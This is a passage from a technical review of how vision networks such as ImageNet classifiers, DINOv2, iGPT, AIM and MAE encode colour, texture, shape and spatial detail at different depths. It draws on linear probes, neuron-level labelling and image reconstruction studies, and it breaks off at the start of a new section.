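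The two-pixel example suggests why this can happen. In the pixels, a spaniel's position is entangled with its colour and background. Layers that separate the animal from the background help identify the breed and also make the animal's position easier to read. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* also reports that object location emerges in networks trained only to categorise objects, much as it does in the brain.

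Other brain studies found low-level properties late in the ventral stream. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* decoded edge orientation from macaque brain activity at every stage from V1 to IT, and describes orientation-responsive units in the top layers of deep networks. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports that activity in monkey IT also reflects overall brightness and area.

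Comparing distances between representations gives a different impression from linear probes. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared the similarities between patterns of human brain activity with those predicted from shape and from category. From V1 to the front of the ventral stream, shape's contribution fell from 18% to 10%, while category's rose from −6% to 40%. Shape information may have become less prominent without being lost, as colour may have in Mahaut and Baroni's classifiers.

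Hong and colleagues' result contradicts the broad claim that classifiers discard all information the label doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about low-level statistics, because a program has to find an object before it can measure its position or pose. Average colour is already readable from the pixels, so later layers can't make it easier to read but could still lose it.

### Colour, shape and texture in synthetic images

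In photographs, particular colours, shapes and textures often occur together, as they do in a lemon. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images in which the three vary independently. Each image in their main set shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and rotation. They trained each network to classify one property, using seven of its ten values, and then trained linear probes for all three. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

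The networks tested were ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Before the networks were trained, a probe could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. It identified shape less accurately and texture less accurately still, but both well above chance.

Training made the property that determined the label easier for probes to read, unless their accuracy was already 100%. The irrelevant properties became harder to read than in the untrained network, but accuracy stayed above chance. The pattern was the same for a second set of images, in which many copies of a small letter (the texture) form a large letter (the shape).

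| Layer | Chance | Untrained | Trained on this property | Trained on the other property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 4.3% | over 60% | higher | lower, but above chance |
| ResNet-50, before averaging | 4.3% | about 25% | higher | lower, but above chance |

This is direct evidence that training on labels can make a property harder for a linear probe to read, not just less prominent. The irrelevant property was statistically independent of the label, so the probe couldn't have inferred it from the class.

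In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties became harder for linear probes to read out across the fully connected layers, but this also happened in the untrained network. For the images with three properties, Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed two of these layers to 29 units each, which could account for part of the loss. They left the effect of width open.

A property can become less readable during training even when it predicts the label. In another experiment, every shape had its own colour, so either property was enough to identify the class. Colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was less readable than before training in two of the three layers tested. When the link was weaker, for instance when half of all triangles were red, the property that only partly predicted the label was generally no more readable than in the untrained network. It became slightly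 more readable only when the two properties matched 90% of the time. Training favoured whichever property had been easier to read beforehand, which meant colour over shape and shape over texture. If the same pattern holds for photographs, average colour should be one of the last properties a classifier loses when colour helps to predict the label.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a stronger decoder could recover what the linear probe missed. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy property, which a weighted sum can compute, and a hard one, which depends on whether two digits differ. When the easy property predicted the label well enough, the networks relied on it and the hard one became difficult to decode. A non-linear decoder did little better than a linear one. Individual digits irrelevant to the label could still be decoded with about 80%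 accuracy, so the networks had mostly lost information about the combination of digits rather than about individual digits.

When Hermann and Lampinen trained one of these small networks to report both the easy and the hard property, the distances between its representations closely resembled those in a network trained only on the easy one. The hard property barely affected the distances, although the network had to compute it to give its answers. They warn that comparisons based on distances can therefore mislead, which matters for nearest neighbours because they are found by distance.

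### Texture in networks trained on photographs

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran similar probes on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each of their 1,200 test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. With 16 kinds of shape and 16 kinds of texture, chance alone would guess either one correctly 6.25% of the time.

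| Layer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Both properties were readable at the end of the convolutional layers. ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in only 16.3% of such images, so the network made little use of shape information that a probe could easily find. Shape became less readable after ResNet-50 averaged over positions, and also across AlexNet's fully connected layers. Hermann and colleagues suggest that these layers remove shape information. Part of the drop in ResNet-50 may occur because averaging gives the probe fewer inputs and discards positions.

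These probes contradict the claim that texture can't be read out from a classifier's last convolutional layer, but they are compatible with Mahaut and Baroni's measurements of how prominent the information is. Elephant skin is also a more meaningful category than roughness, and recognising it helps a classifier predict ImageNet labels.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 transformers on 18 image collections in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, averaging over patches each time. Their results allow a comparison of training methods. One collection was the Describable Textures Dataset, which has categories such as "braided". The table shows the results for transformers with 307 million parameters. The last column is the best accuracy at any layer, including the intermediate steps inside each layer.

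| Network | Training | Texture accuracy, last layer | Best anywhere in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| AIMv2 | Autoregressive prediction | 83.9% | 84.5% |

At the last layer, texture probes scored 9 percentage points lower on the label-trained ViT than on DINOv2, but most of this gap did not arise in the ViT's final layers. A probe on its best layer reached only 75.2%, at most 2.6 points above the last layer, so texture categories were apparently never as easy to read from the classifier as from DINOv2. The gap fits the idea that classifiers keep less about texture, but the two networks were also trained on different data, so the objective may not be the cause.

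Across all 18 datasets, probing the best location beat probing the last layer by an average of 4.4 points in ViT, which was trained on labels, compared with 2.4 in DINOv2, 1.7 in DINOv3 and 1.8 in AIMv2. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best location was often in the middle of the last block's feed-forward network rather than in an earlier layer. The activations there usually have more dimensions than the block's output, so some of the advantage may come from giving the probe more inputs.

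### Shuffled photographs

Jenni, Jin and Favaro (2020), in *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics*, tested a different kind of image statistic. They cut photographs into a 4-by-4 grid, shuffled the tiles and used a generative network to fill in the seams, so that each small region still looked natural but the whole did not. They trained a linear classifier to tell the shuffled photographs from the originals, using features from a network's fifth convolutional layer. The classifier was right 78% of the time with features from a network trained on labels and 85% with features from their own self-supervised method. Guessing would give 50%.

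Jenni and colleagues' method may have had an advantage, because its training task is closely related to spotting shuffled images. The network learns to recognise whether an image has been rotated, warped or partly filled in by a generative network, all of which disturb the global arrangement but leave local patches looking natural. Jenni and colleagues did not use the shuffled images themselves in training.

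The result is also weak evidence about the three statistics that Mahaut and Baroni measured, because shuffling the tiles of a photograph barely changes its average colour, edge density or texture complexity. A network could record all three perfectly and still fail the test. The 7-point gap therefore concerns how well a layer encodes the arrangement of an image. In AlexNet, which Jenni and colleagues used for their own method, three more layers follow the fifth convolutional layer.

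### Colour and texture in individual neurons

Some researchers examine what each neuron (one output of a layer) responds to, instead of combining all the outputs in a probe. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers with the same architecture: a label-trained ViT, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. For each of the 768 neurons in every block, they recorded which of 113,305 images activated it most. They then labelled the neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words CLIP scored as the best description of those images. They analysed only neurons whose label fitted better than the average for the layer, which left a little over 300 per block.

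Colours were the main category in the first block of all four networks. In the label-trained ViT, 19 neurons in that block had the label "green". By the last block, colour neurons had almost disappeared from every network, including DINOv2 and MAE. Texture and material neurons became rarer towards the end but did not vanish. MAE had the most of them, with almost half of its labelled neurons in the middle layers.

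This seems to conflict with Mahaut and Baroni's finding that DINOv2, unlike the classifiers, still groups images by colour. Both results can be true, because a layer can encode colour across many neurons, none of which responds mainly to colour, and a neuron labelled "grass" also carries information about green. The neighbour test also used a much larger version of DINOv2. A linear probe for colour warmth on the last layer of both versions would help explain the difference.

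The same study shows that the share of colour neurons can recover when the labels depend on colour. Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers to distinguish eight kinds of blood cell, a task in which colour and shape matter most. The share of colour and texture neurons rose, while the share of neurons for animals, plants and other natural things fell. Retraining on 200 bird species also increased the share of colour neurons.

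Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) traced connections between such concepts in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained an auxiliary model to describe each layer's activity using a few features from a dictionary of 6,144, and to predict from those features what the feed-forward parts of that layer and later layers would compute. The auxiliary model's weights show how strongly one feature influences another. To check that these connections mattered, they switched off the ten most strongly connected features for each class. Accuracy fell from 76% to 62% in DINO and from 70% to 44% in a label-trained ViT, much more than when they switched off random features.

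DINO's strongest connections ran between its early and middle layers and involved colours and textures. In the label-trained ViT, most influence passed between adjacent layers, and abstract concepts such as "cat" appeared before the end of the network. In CLIP, the deep layers were the most densely connected. DINO may therefore rely more on low-level properties than the classifier does, but well before its output. The method also captures self-attention only indirectly.

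In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe on CLIP's last layer to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The probe correctly classified only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. This rose to 71% after the researchers switched off features linked to the backgrounds, so CLIP's last layer must have contained readable information about the background.

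### Spatial detail before the output

Networks trained on objectives other than classification can also represent useful detail better in earlier layers than in their output. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 2 billion parameters to match images and videos with captions. Its output was excellent for classification and retrieval, but the best features for other tasks were in intermediate layers, at a different depth for each task. With the network's weights frozen, features from these layers rivalled DINOv2's on spatial tasks such as depth estimation and tracking, which require detail about each part of an image.

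Bolya and colleagues trained the network further to bring the spatial detail to the output, partly by having it reproduce its own intermediate features. This shows that the final layers could carry the detail if training rewarded it, but whether the detail was recoverable from the original output remains unclear, since the additional training changed the weights. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" doesn't specify where the edge of the lawn runs, which may be why the original training did not keep such detail accessible at the end.

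Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024), in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, tested how much spatial detail 22 self-supervised networks encode, most of them trained without labels on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at separating them from backgrounds (R² = 0.70). Recognition was much more weakly related to estimating depth (R² = 0.23) and surface orientation (R² = 0.08). A network's classification accuracy therefore predicts little about how well it encodes a scene's geometry.

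Two forms of masked image modelling performed very differently on this study's spatial tasks. MAE, which predicts hidden pixels, did worse than most of the other networks, while MaskFeat, which predicts features of the hidden patches, did better than most networks with similar recognition scores. Generative training alone evidently doesn't make all kinds of visual detail easy to extract. However, the scores for most tasks came from a non-linear decoder that combined features from four depths, so they don't show what the last layer contained.

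### Contrast at the output of self-supervised networks

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, avoided trained probes altogether, because a probe trained to compare contrasts can introduce a bias of its own. They gave 45 image encoders pairs of simple patterns from research on human vision, such as a faint patch of stripes on a grey background and the same background without stripes. They then measured the angle between the two representations:

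S = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

S is 0 if the representations point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers tested whether S grew with contrast the way visibility does for people.

None of the encoders closely matched human sensitivity to faint stripes on plain grey. Some showed no difference between plain grey and most patterns near the limit of human vision. Many were also less sensitive than people to very broad stripes, perhaps because they had learned in training to ignore gradual changes in lighting. The encoders matched people better on contrast masking, where a pattern is harder to see on top of a similar one. The best versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matched human results about as well as a model built to imitate low-level human vision. DINOv2 was closest to people overall.

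S depends on angles between representations, so it measures prominence, as the nearest-neighbour score does. The result therefore supports Mahaut and Baroni's finding that low-level properties still shape distances in DINOv2's late layers. Cai and colleagues tested foundation and generative models but no standard ImageNet classifiers, so we can't tell from their results whether a classifier's output would be less sensitive to contrast.

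## How content changes with depth in models that predict pixels or tokens

A classifier's last layer is used to predict labels, while the last layer of a next-pixel predictor such as iGPT is used to predict pixels. If late layers mainly hold the information needed for these predictions, classifiers should lose information about colour and texture towards the end, and pixel predictors should regain it. Most studies of pixel predictors have tested this indirectly, by training a linear probe for object class at each depth.

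### Why class information should peak in the middle

Suppose iGPT is predicting the next pixel in a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn, just after a brown pixel near the tip of an ear. A linear step after the last layer has to give the probability of each possible colour. The next pixel could be more ear or the start of the lawn, and earlier pixels help predict which, because they show the head, the direction it faces and how far the ears hang down. Information about the kind of animal is useful here, so it should build up over the first layers. Once the network has computed a forecast, say 60% brown and 40% green, the breed is no longer needed for the prediction, and a brown-necked goose on the same lawn could produce the same forecast.

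In the iGPT paper, Chen and colleagues suggested that the network works in two such phases. Each position first gathers context from the pixels before it, then uses this context to predict the next pixel. This resembles an encoder followed by a decoder, except that iGPT's layers all have the same width and connections, so training alone determines where the second phase begins.

Under the two-phase account, class information should decline near the output, but the last layer need not describe the image's low-level statistics better than the middle layers do. The last layer describes a forecast, and forecasts smooth over unpredictable detail. For a speckle in the grass, the best forecast spreads the probability over several greens.

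Researchers usually average these forecasts over all positions, which should preserve the photograph's overall colour. Edge density depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, and averaging removes most of these. This may be another reason Mahaut and Baroni found strong grouping by colour in iGPT's late layers, but grouping by edges and texture only slightly above the classifiers' level. iGPT's tiny input images could also explain this pattern.

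### Probes on iGPT

Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 48 layers of iGPT-L. On all three labelled image datasets they used, probe accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then declined up to the penultimate layer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Image GPT*, describes a sharp rise followed by a mild fall.

On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a probe on iGPT's best layer reached 96.3% accuracy, and a probe on its final layer scored only 2.4 percentage points lower. That is about 94%, the same as a probe on ResNet-152, a large convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Yet by the information imbalance that Acevedo and colleagues measured, images of the same class are barely closer together at the end of iGPT than shuffled pairs. The two results come from different images, and ten classes are easier to tell apart than the many kinds of object in ImageNet. Even so, they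 suggest that a probe can still recover class information near iGPT's output, but that this information has little effect on the distances between images there. Background colour might survive in a classifier in the same way.

When Chen and colleagues retrained the whole iGPT network to classify images, they first attached the label output to the layer with the best probe accuracy. This trained faster, but attaching it after the last layer eventually gave better results. The late layers can therefore support classification when trained for it. They also combined the features of five neighbouring layers from the larger iGPT-XL, which raised ImageNet probe accuracy from 68.7% to 72.0%. The gain may mean that adjacent layers hold somewhat different information, but the probe also had five times as many inputs.

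### Predicting tokens instead of pixels

A photograph of normal size has too many pixels for iGPT's method, so later models first compressed the image. *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained an autoencoder that turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192 codes. A second network, VIM, learned to predict each token from those before it. *GIVT* (Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer, 2023) replaced the codes with tokens that are each a list of 16 continuous numbers, and its network predicts a probability distribution over them.

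| Model | What it predicts | Layers | Best layers for a class probe | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-L | Next pixel | 48 | Around the middle | 60.3% |
| VIM-Base | Next code | 24 | 10 | 65.1% |
| VIM-Large | Next code | 36 | 15 | 73.2% |
| GIVT | Next list of numbers | 24 | 10 to 20 | 65.1% |

Yu and colleagues chose layers about 42% of the way through both sizes of VIM, which is also where Acevedo and colleagues found semantic grouping in iGPT. The exact depth matters little, since the middle block did nearly as well. Accuracy in VIM-Base rose quickly after the first block and dropped in the last few, and Yu and colleagues also compared the network to an encoder followed by a decoder. In GIVT, the good layers span almost half of the network. Tschannen and colleagues found them with quick probes using 25 labelled images per class, then used layer 18 for the full ImageNet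 test.

The last layers of these networks return to tokens, not pixels, and the tokens may already lack some low-level detail. GIVT's autoencoder adds noise to its tokens. When Tschannen and colleagues encoded the same photograph several times and decoded each version, the layout stayed the same but the fine textures changed. The noisy tokens therefore don't determine the original texture, and by the data-processing inequality, the network that takes them as input can't recover it. If GIVT's last layer lacked fine texture, the cause might be the compression rather than the prediction task.

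The autoencoder can also bring in information from labels. Researchers often train such autoencoders with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a VGG classifier computes from the original image and the reconstruction. Yu and colleagues left this loss out of the models they probed because VGG was trained on labels and could have passed on class information.

### AIM moves pixel prediction into a separate head

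If the last layers of a pixel predictor specialise in pixels, adding extra layers for that job should leave more class information at the end of the original network. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* with AIM, a vision transformer that predicts the pixels of each patch from the patches before it. They added a head of up to 12 blocks, which processes each patch separately, after the main network, or trunk. After training, they removed the head and probed the trunk's last layer.

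| Head during training | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
| 6 blocks | 65.3% |
| 8 blocks | 68.1% |
| 12 blocks | 70.0% |

El-Nouby and colleagues suggest that the head specialises in the low-level signals needed to predict pixels accurately, which lets the trunk learn more abstract features. The steady improvement with depth fits this explanation. But they measured only class accuracy, so the trunk may not have lost any low-level information. The head receives only the trunk's output, so that output must still contain any information the head uses to predict pixels.

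Even with the full head, the best layer in all four sizes of AIM came before the end of the trunk and scored 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points higher on ImageNet than the last layer. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, El-Nouby and colleagues reported results for layer 20 and the last layer, 32, on 15 image datasets. They used an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch and then applies a linear classifier. The table shows six of the 15 datasets.

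| What the probe had to recognise | Layer 20 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Objects in infographics | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| Texture categories such as "braided" | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Genetic treatment of cells under a microscope | 8.4% | 10.1% |

The last layer fell furthest behind layer 20 on infographics, where drawing styles vary and an object's shape matters more than its surface. It was no worse on satellite images and one set of tissue samples, and it was better on the microscope images. Colour and fine texture are important clues in these three collections, so the results are some evidence that late layers represent local detail more than objects. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the differences on satellite and tissue images are tiny.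 Layer 20 also did better on a second collection of tissue samples and on the texture categories, although these categories are partly semantic. Probing both layers for edge density or average colour would be a more direct test.

The prediction target also varies among models that predict pixels. AIM did best when the researchers normalised each target patch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as He and colleagues had proposed for MAE. Linear probe accuracy was 70.0% with this target and 67.5% with raw pixel values. Normalising keeps the pattern of light and dark but removes the overall brightness and contrast, so a network trained this way doesn't need to encode these two low-level statistics of the next patch in its output.

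The order of the patches also affected the probe's accuracy. With causal attention, in which each patch draws only on earlier ones, the linear probe reached 69.5% when AIM processed the patches row by row and 65.8% when it processed them in a fixed random order. In the random order, prediction gets much easier towards the end because the earlier patches come from all over the image. El-Nouby and colleagues think that a task that stays difficult throughout makes the network retain more information about the image.

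### Later autoregressive models

Some later work replaced pixels with more abstract targets. *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (2023) has the network predict semantic tokens, on the grounds that pixels are noisy and redundant. With a semantic target, the final layers are less likely to return to local detail. In the texture probes by Odonnat and colleagues, AIM's successor AIMv2 did almost as well at its last layer as at its best location, so autoregressive models do not always show a marked decline.

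In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) returned to predicting raw pixels. They trained modern versions of iGPT on 300 million images and measured how accuracy grows with computation. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, they fitted trends to small training runs and predicted that a larger run would reach 46.39% accuracy on ImageNet, and it reached 46.41%. They estimated that next-pixel prediction would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80%, roughly two thousand times as many as MAE used to reach a comparable accuracy.

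The same study found that, as the computing budget grows, the amount of training data should grow three to five times faster for the best image completions than for the best classification. A network can therefore keep improving at predicting pixels without a matching gain in class information, as one would expect if the two depend on partly different image properties. Yan and colleagues tested a range of layers in each model and reported the best result, as is now usual, so their classification scores describe the best layer and not the layers near the output.

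### Masked models and where the decoder begins

MAE also predicts pixels, but its encoder and decoder are separate networks. The encoder's last layer corresponds to a point inside iGPT before the features have been fully converted back to pixels. The encoder's output must still contain the information the decoder needs to fill in the hidden patches, which in the five-patch image was the class and the background colour.

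Masked models without a separate decoder have done worse in class probes. Chen and colleagues trained a version of iGPT-L that predicted 15% of the pixels from the rest. On CIFAR-10, its probe accuracy was lower than the next-pixel model's at every layer, and on ImageNet its best layer scored 6 percentage points lower. When they retrained all the weights for classification, the gap almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, and the masked model did slightly better on ImageNet.

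The masked iGPT's weaker results may be due more to an easy task than to its architecture. With only 15% of the pixels missing, the network can usually guess a pixel from its immediate neighbours without recognising the object. When El-Nouby and colleagues trained AIM's architecture to predict hidden patches, the amount hidden mattered far more than whether the network predicted in sequence. An attentive probe reached 70.3% with half of the patches hidden and 77.8% with three-quarters hidden, compared with 78.2% for next-patch prediction.

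Other comparisons fit the idea that a separate decoder helps, but the models also differ in other ways. In tests by El-Nouby and colleagues, MAE reached 80.9% on ImageNet, while BEiT, which predicts masked tokens without a separate decoder, reached 62.2%. MAE was also the larger network, and the two had different targets and training images. MAGE, a token model with a separate encoder and decoder, reached 78.9% with a linear probe, compared with 65.1% for GIVT. Tschannen and colleagues attribute the gap to MAGE's architecture, though MAGE also has about a third more parameters.

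In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison of objectives. They trained MAE and DINOv3 from scratch on the same 1,000-class ImageNet collection, both with a ViT-L encoder, and tested the final layer.

| Training method | Nearest-neighbour vote | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 31.4% | 60.3% |
| DINOv3 | 82.2% | 83.4% |

In DINOv3, the linear-probe and nearest-neighbour scores are almost equal. In MAE, the linear probe is nearly twice as accurate as the nearest-neighbour classifier, so properties other than class must account for much of the distance between images. Low-level statistics are obvious candidates because pixel error depends heavily on broad areas of light and colour. However, position, pose or layout could produce the same gap, and the two scores can't distinguish these from colour. MAE was trained for about 160 passes through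 the images and DINOv3 for about 200. This is short for MAE, whose accuracy usually keeps improving for much longer.

The study's main experiment shows that the depth profile also depends on how training proceeds. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues started with four layers and repeatedly added four more by copying existing ones until the network reached full depth. For MAE with ViT-L, copying the last four layers each time raised the linear score from 60.3% to 63.6% and used about a fifth less computation. The improvement was often larger in the middle layers than at the end.

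Growth also changed the layers' attention patterns. In the grown MAE encoders, attention alternated between distant and nearby patches, matching the four-layer steps. In the grown DINOv3 encoders, it moved from nearby to distant patches earlier than usual. A masked model therefore doesn't have to have one global phase followed by one local phase, and two networks with the same objective and final architecture can organise their layers differently.

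### Hong's analysis of next-patch prediction

What can a network learn about a scene by predicting the next patch? Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, answers this with an identity. It assumes that a hidden scene generates all the patches and that each patch adds its own private noise. Once the scene is known, earlier patches say nothing more about the next one. Then

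I(past; next) = I(past; scene) − I(past; scene | next)

The left side is the information the past contains about the next patch, and the last term is the information about the scene that the past contains but the next patch does not.

The proof calculates in two ways how much information the past gives about the scene and the next patch together. If we count the scene first, the total is I(past; scene), because by assumption the past gives no further information about the next patch once the scene is known. This must equal the total if we count the next patch first, which is I(past; next) plus the information the past still gives about the scene, I(past; scene | next).

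In the five-patch image, the scene consists of the class (1 bit) and the background colour (2 bits), and the speckles are private noise. The past contains all 3 bits of the scene. The next patch does too, so the last term is zero and the past provides 3 bits of information about the next patch. If the next patch shows only background, the class bit is missing from it. The past still contains all 3 bits of the scene, but it provides only 3 − 1 = 2 bits about the next patch, and a network can predict that patch as well as possible from the colour alone.

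Hong intends "the scene" to mean things like class, object extent and coarse layout, and treats fine texture that neighbouring patches don't share as noise. But the identity covers anything that patches share, including the average colour of a lawn and the typical roughness of gravel. Next-patch prediction therefore rewards a network for encoding these properties somewhere. For patches of plain background, it rewards encoding them more than encoding the class.

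The identity doesn't specify which layer should hold this information. Hong addresses that question for next-embedding prediction, in which the network predicts the next patch's embedding, a list of numbers that a single linear step computes from the patch's pixels. The loss is lowest when the network's output points in the same direction as the embedding. Information about the scene has to be present in the middle of the network to help choose this direction, but much of it has no further use at the output. Hong therefore predicts that class probes will do best at an intermediate layer. The same argument doesn't require a peak in the middle of a network that predicts pixels through a separate linear head.

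In Hong's experiments, each layer has 192 numbers per patch, and a colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 48. The pixel head computes 48 weighted sums of the 192 numbers, so at least 144 directions in the last layer don't affect the loss and could hold information about the image's class. By contrast, the embedding loss compares all 192 numbers with the target, so anything extra in the output makes the match worse.

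### Hong's tests and the tension with iGPT

Hong trained small six-block transformers on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The linear probes were applied to the representation of the last patch, the only one that can contain information from the whole image.

| Images and target | Best block | Output | Linear classifier on raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, next embedding | 87.3% | 77.2% | 91.6% |
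| MNIST, next pixels | 89.6% | 87.1% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, next embedding | 32.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10, next pixels | 33.4% | 33.4% | 32.1% |

The embedding models lost 10.1 and 4.0 percentage points between their best block and their output, as predicted. The pixel models lost 2.5 points on digits and none on CIFAR-10.

iGPT appears to contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because it predicts pixels through a linear step and its probe accuracy still falls after the middle. It had room to keep the class, too. iGPT-L's last layer has 1,536 numbers per position and only 512 colour scores to compute from them, which leaves at least 1,024 directions free. So spare directions allow class information to stay but don't ensure that it does. Without any reward for keeping it, later layers may overwrite it or let it fade.

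However, these results conflict less than they seem to. Hong's pixel model lost 2.5 points on digits, and iGPT lost 2.4 on CIFAR-10. Only Hong's CIFAR-10 model showed no decline, and it had little accuracy to lose, since its best score was 1.3 points above that of a linear classifier on raw pixels. iGPT reached 96.3% on the same dataset. It also had 48 layers instead of six, so many more layers could serve as a separate decoding phase.

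Hong trained each model once, for 8 passes through the digits and 16 through CIFAR-10, and presents the runs as checks on the direction of each effect. The probes read the output at the last patch, which has no next patch to predict, so the loss never applied to that output directly. The network's shared weights still process the last patch like the others, but averaging over all positions, as in iGPT, might give a different profile.

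One of Hong's control experiments shows how little a class probe can reveal about the rest of a representation. Next-embedding prediction normally blocks gradients through the target embeddings, which discourages the network from giving every patch the same embedding. When Hong removed this block on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the patch embeddings, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially, fell from 21.0 to 2.1. Most of the variation between patches, including their colours and edges, then lay in about two directions. The best class probe's score barely changed, going from 32.2% to 32.7%.

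## How well images can be rebuilt from final-layer features

Rebuilding a photograph from a layer's features tests many properties at once, such as the colour of a lawn, the outline of a dog and the grain of a gravel path, whereas a linear probe tests only one labelled property. The decoder can also be as complex as the researcher likes. Reconstruction is therefore the most direct evidence about what is recoverable from a layer, but it is weak evidence about what is prominent there or what the network uses.

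### Two ways from features back to pixels

Feature inversion starts with an image of random pixels and changes it step by step until the network responds to it as it did to the original photograph. If f(x) stands for the layer's features for an image x, and h for the features of the original, the method looks for

x* = argmin L(f(x), h)

where L measures the difference between two sets of features, for example as a squared error. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this method on classifiers in 2015. It is slow, because every photograph needs its own search. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network, a decoder, to produce the photograph from the features in a single pass. They recovered colours and rough layout from a classifier's top layers, which is hard to square with the idea that classifiers erase colour altogether.

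Suppose a layer records only the sum of a lawn's red and green values. For a lawn with red 65 and green 135, it records 200. Feature inversion might produce a brownish lawn with red 120 and green 80, which has the same sum. No decoder could tell the two lawns apart from that sum, so this proves that the layer lost the difference between them.

A trained decoder would hide this loss. It has learned from its training photographs that lawns usually have about twice as much green as red, so it would output red 67 and green 133, which is almost right. It would give the same output for a dried-out lawn with red 120 and green 80, which would be badly wrong.

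A decoder proves that information is present only when it gets details right that it could not have guessed. A poor reconstruction proves little with either method, because the search can get stuck and the decoder can be too small or badly trained. (Researchers have also shown people images matched to a network's late layers, but those experiments concern what the network uses.)

The colours in a reconstruction may be inferred from the objects in the image rather than stored in the features. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, fitted a linear map from the features of greyscale photographs to the features of the same photographs in colour. When they applied the map to new greyscale photographs and decoded the result, grass, trees, sky and skin came out in the right colours. A green lawn in a reconstruction may therefore show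 only that the layer encodes "grass".

### Colour in the last layer of SigLIP2

In another experiment, the same researchers swapped the red and blue channels of photographs, which turns a blue sky orange, and gave the altered images to SigLIP2, a vision transformer trained partly to match images with captions. Their decoder, trained only on ordinary photographs, still rebuilt the images with their unnatural colours. It could not have guessed these colours from its training, so SigLIP2's last layer must encode them.

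The experiment also revealed how the layer encodes them. From 1,024 pairs of normal and swapped photographs, Allakhverdov and colleagues computed a single matrix Q that turns the features of one version into those of the other, patch by patch:

f* = Q f, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition means that Q preserves lengths and angles. The second means that applying Q twice returns the original features, just as swapping the channels twice restores the original photograph. Multiplying a new photograph's features by Q and decoding the result gave nearly the same image as swapping the channels in the pixels.

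This matters for colour warmth, which Mahaut and Baroni measured by comparing the red and blue channels, because swapping the channels reverses the difference between them. A matrix that meets both conditions splits every list of features into two parts, one that it leaves unchanged and one whose sign it flips. A weighted sum that measured warmth would have to change sign after the swap, so it could use only the second part. A linear probe could probably read warmth from this layer, although the researchers did not train one.

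Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP2 with its predecessor, SigLIP. Both have the same architecture and 93 million parameters. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, to match its own outputs across views of an image and to predict hidden patches. For each version, they trained a decoder with squared error on 115,000 photographs. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes tested, from 224 to 512 pixels a side.

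This suggests that training on tasks about the image itself makes a network keep more detail than training on captions alone. But the training data also differed, since SigLIP was trained on only the English part of a large web collection and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part. To score each reconstruction, the researchers passed it and the original through CLIP or SigLIP2 and measured the angle between the two outputs. These networks mainly encode what an image shows, so a reconstruction with the right objects and slightly wrong colours could still score well.

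Encoder versions that took higher-resolution images gave better reconstructions, even though the number of features per pixel stayed the same. Resolution therefore confounds the wider ranking of encoders, in which DINOv2 received images 518 pixels a side and most versions of CLIP received images 224 pixels a side.

### Inverting a classifier and DINOv2 with the same method

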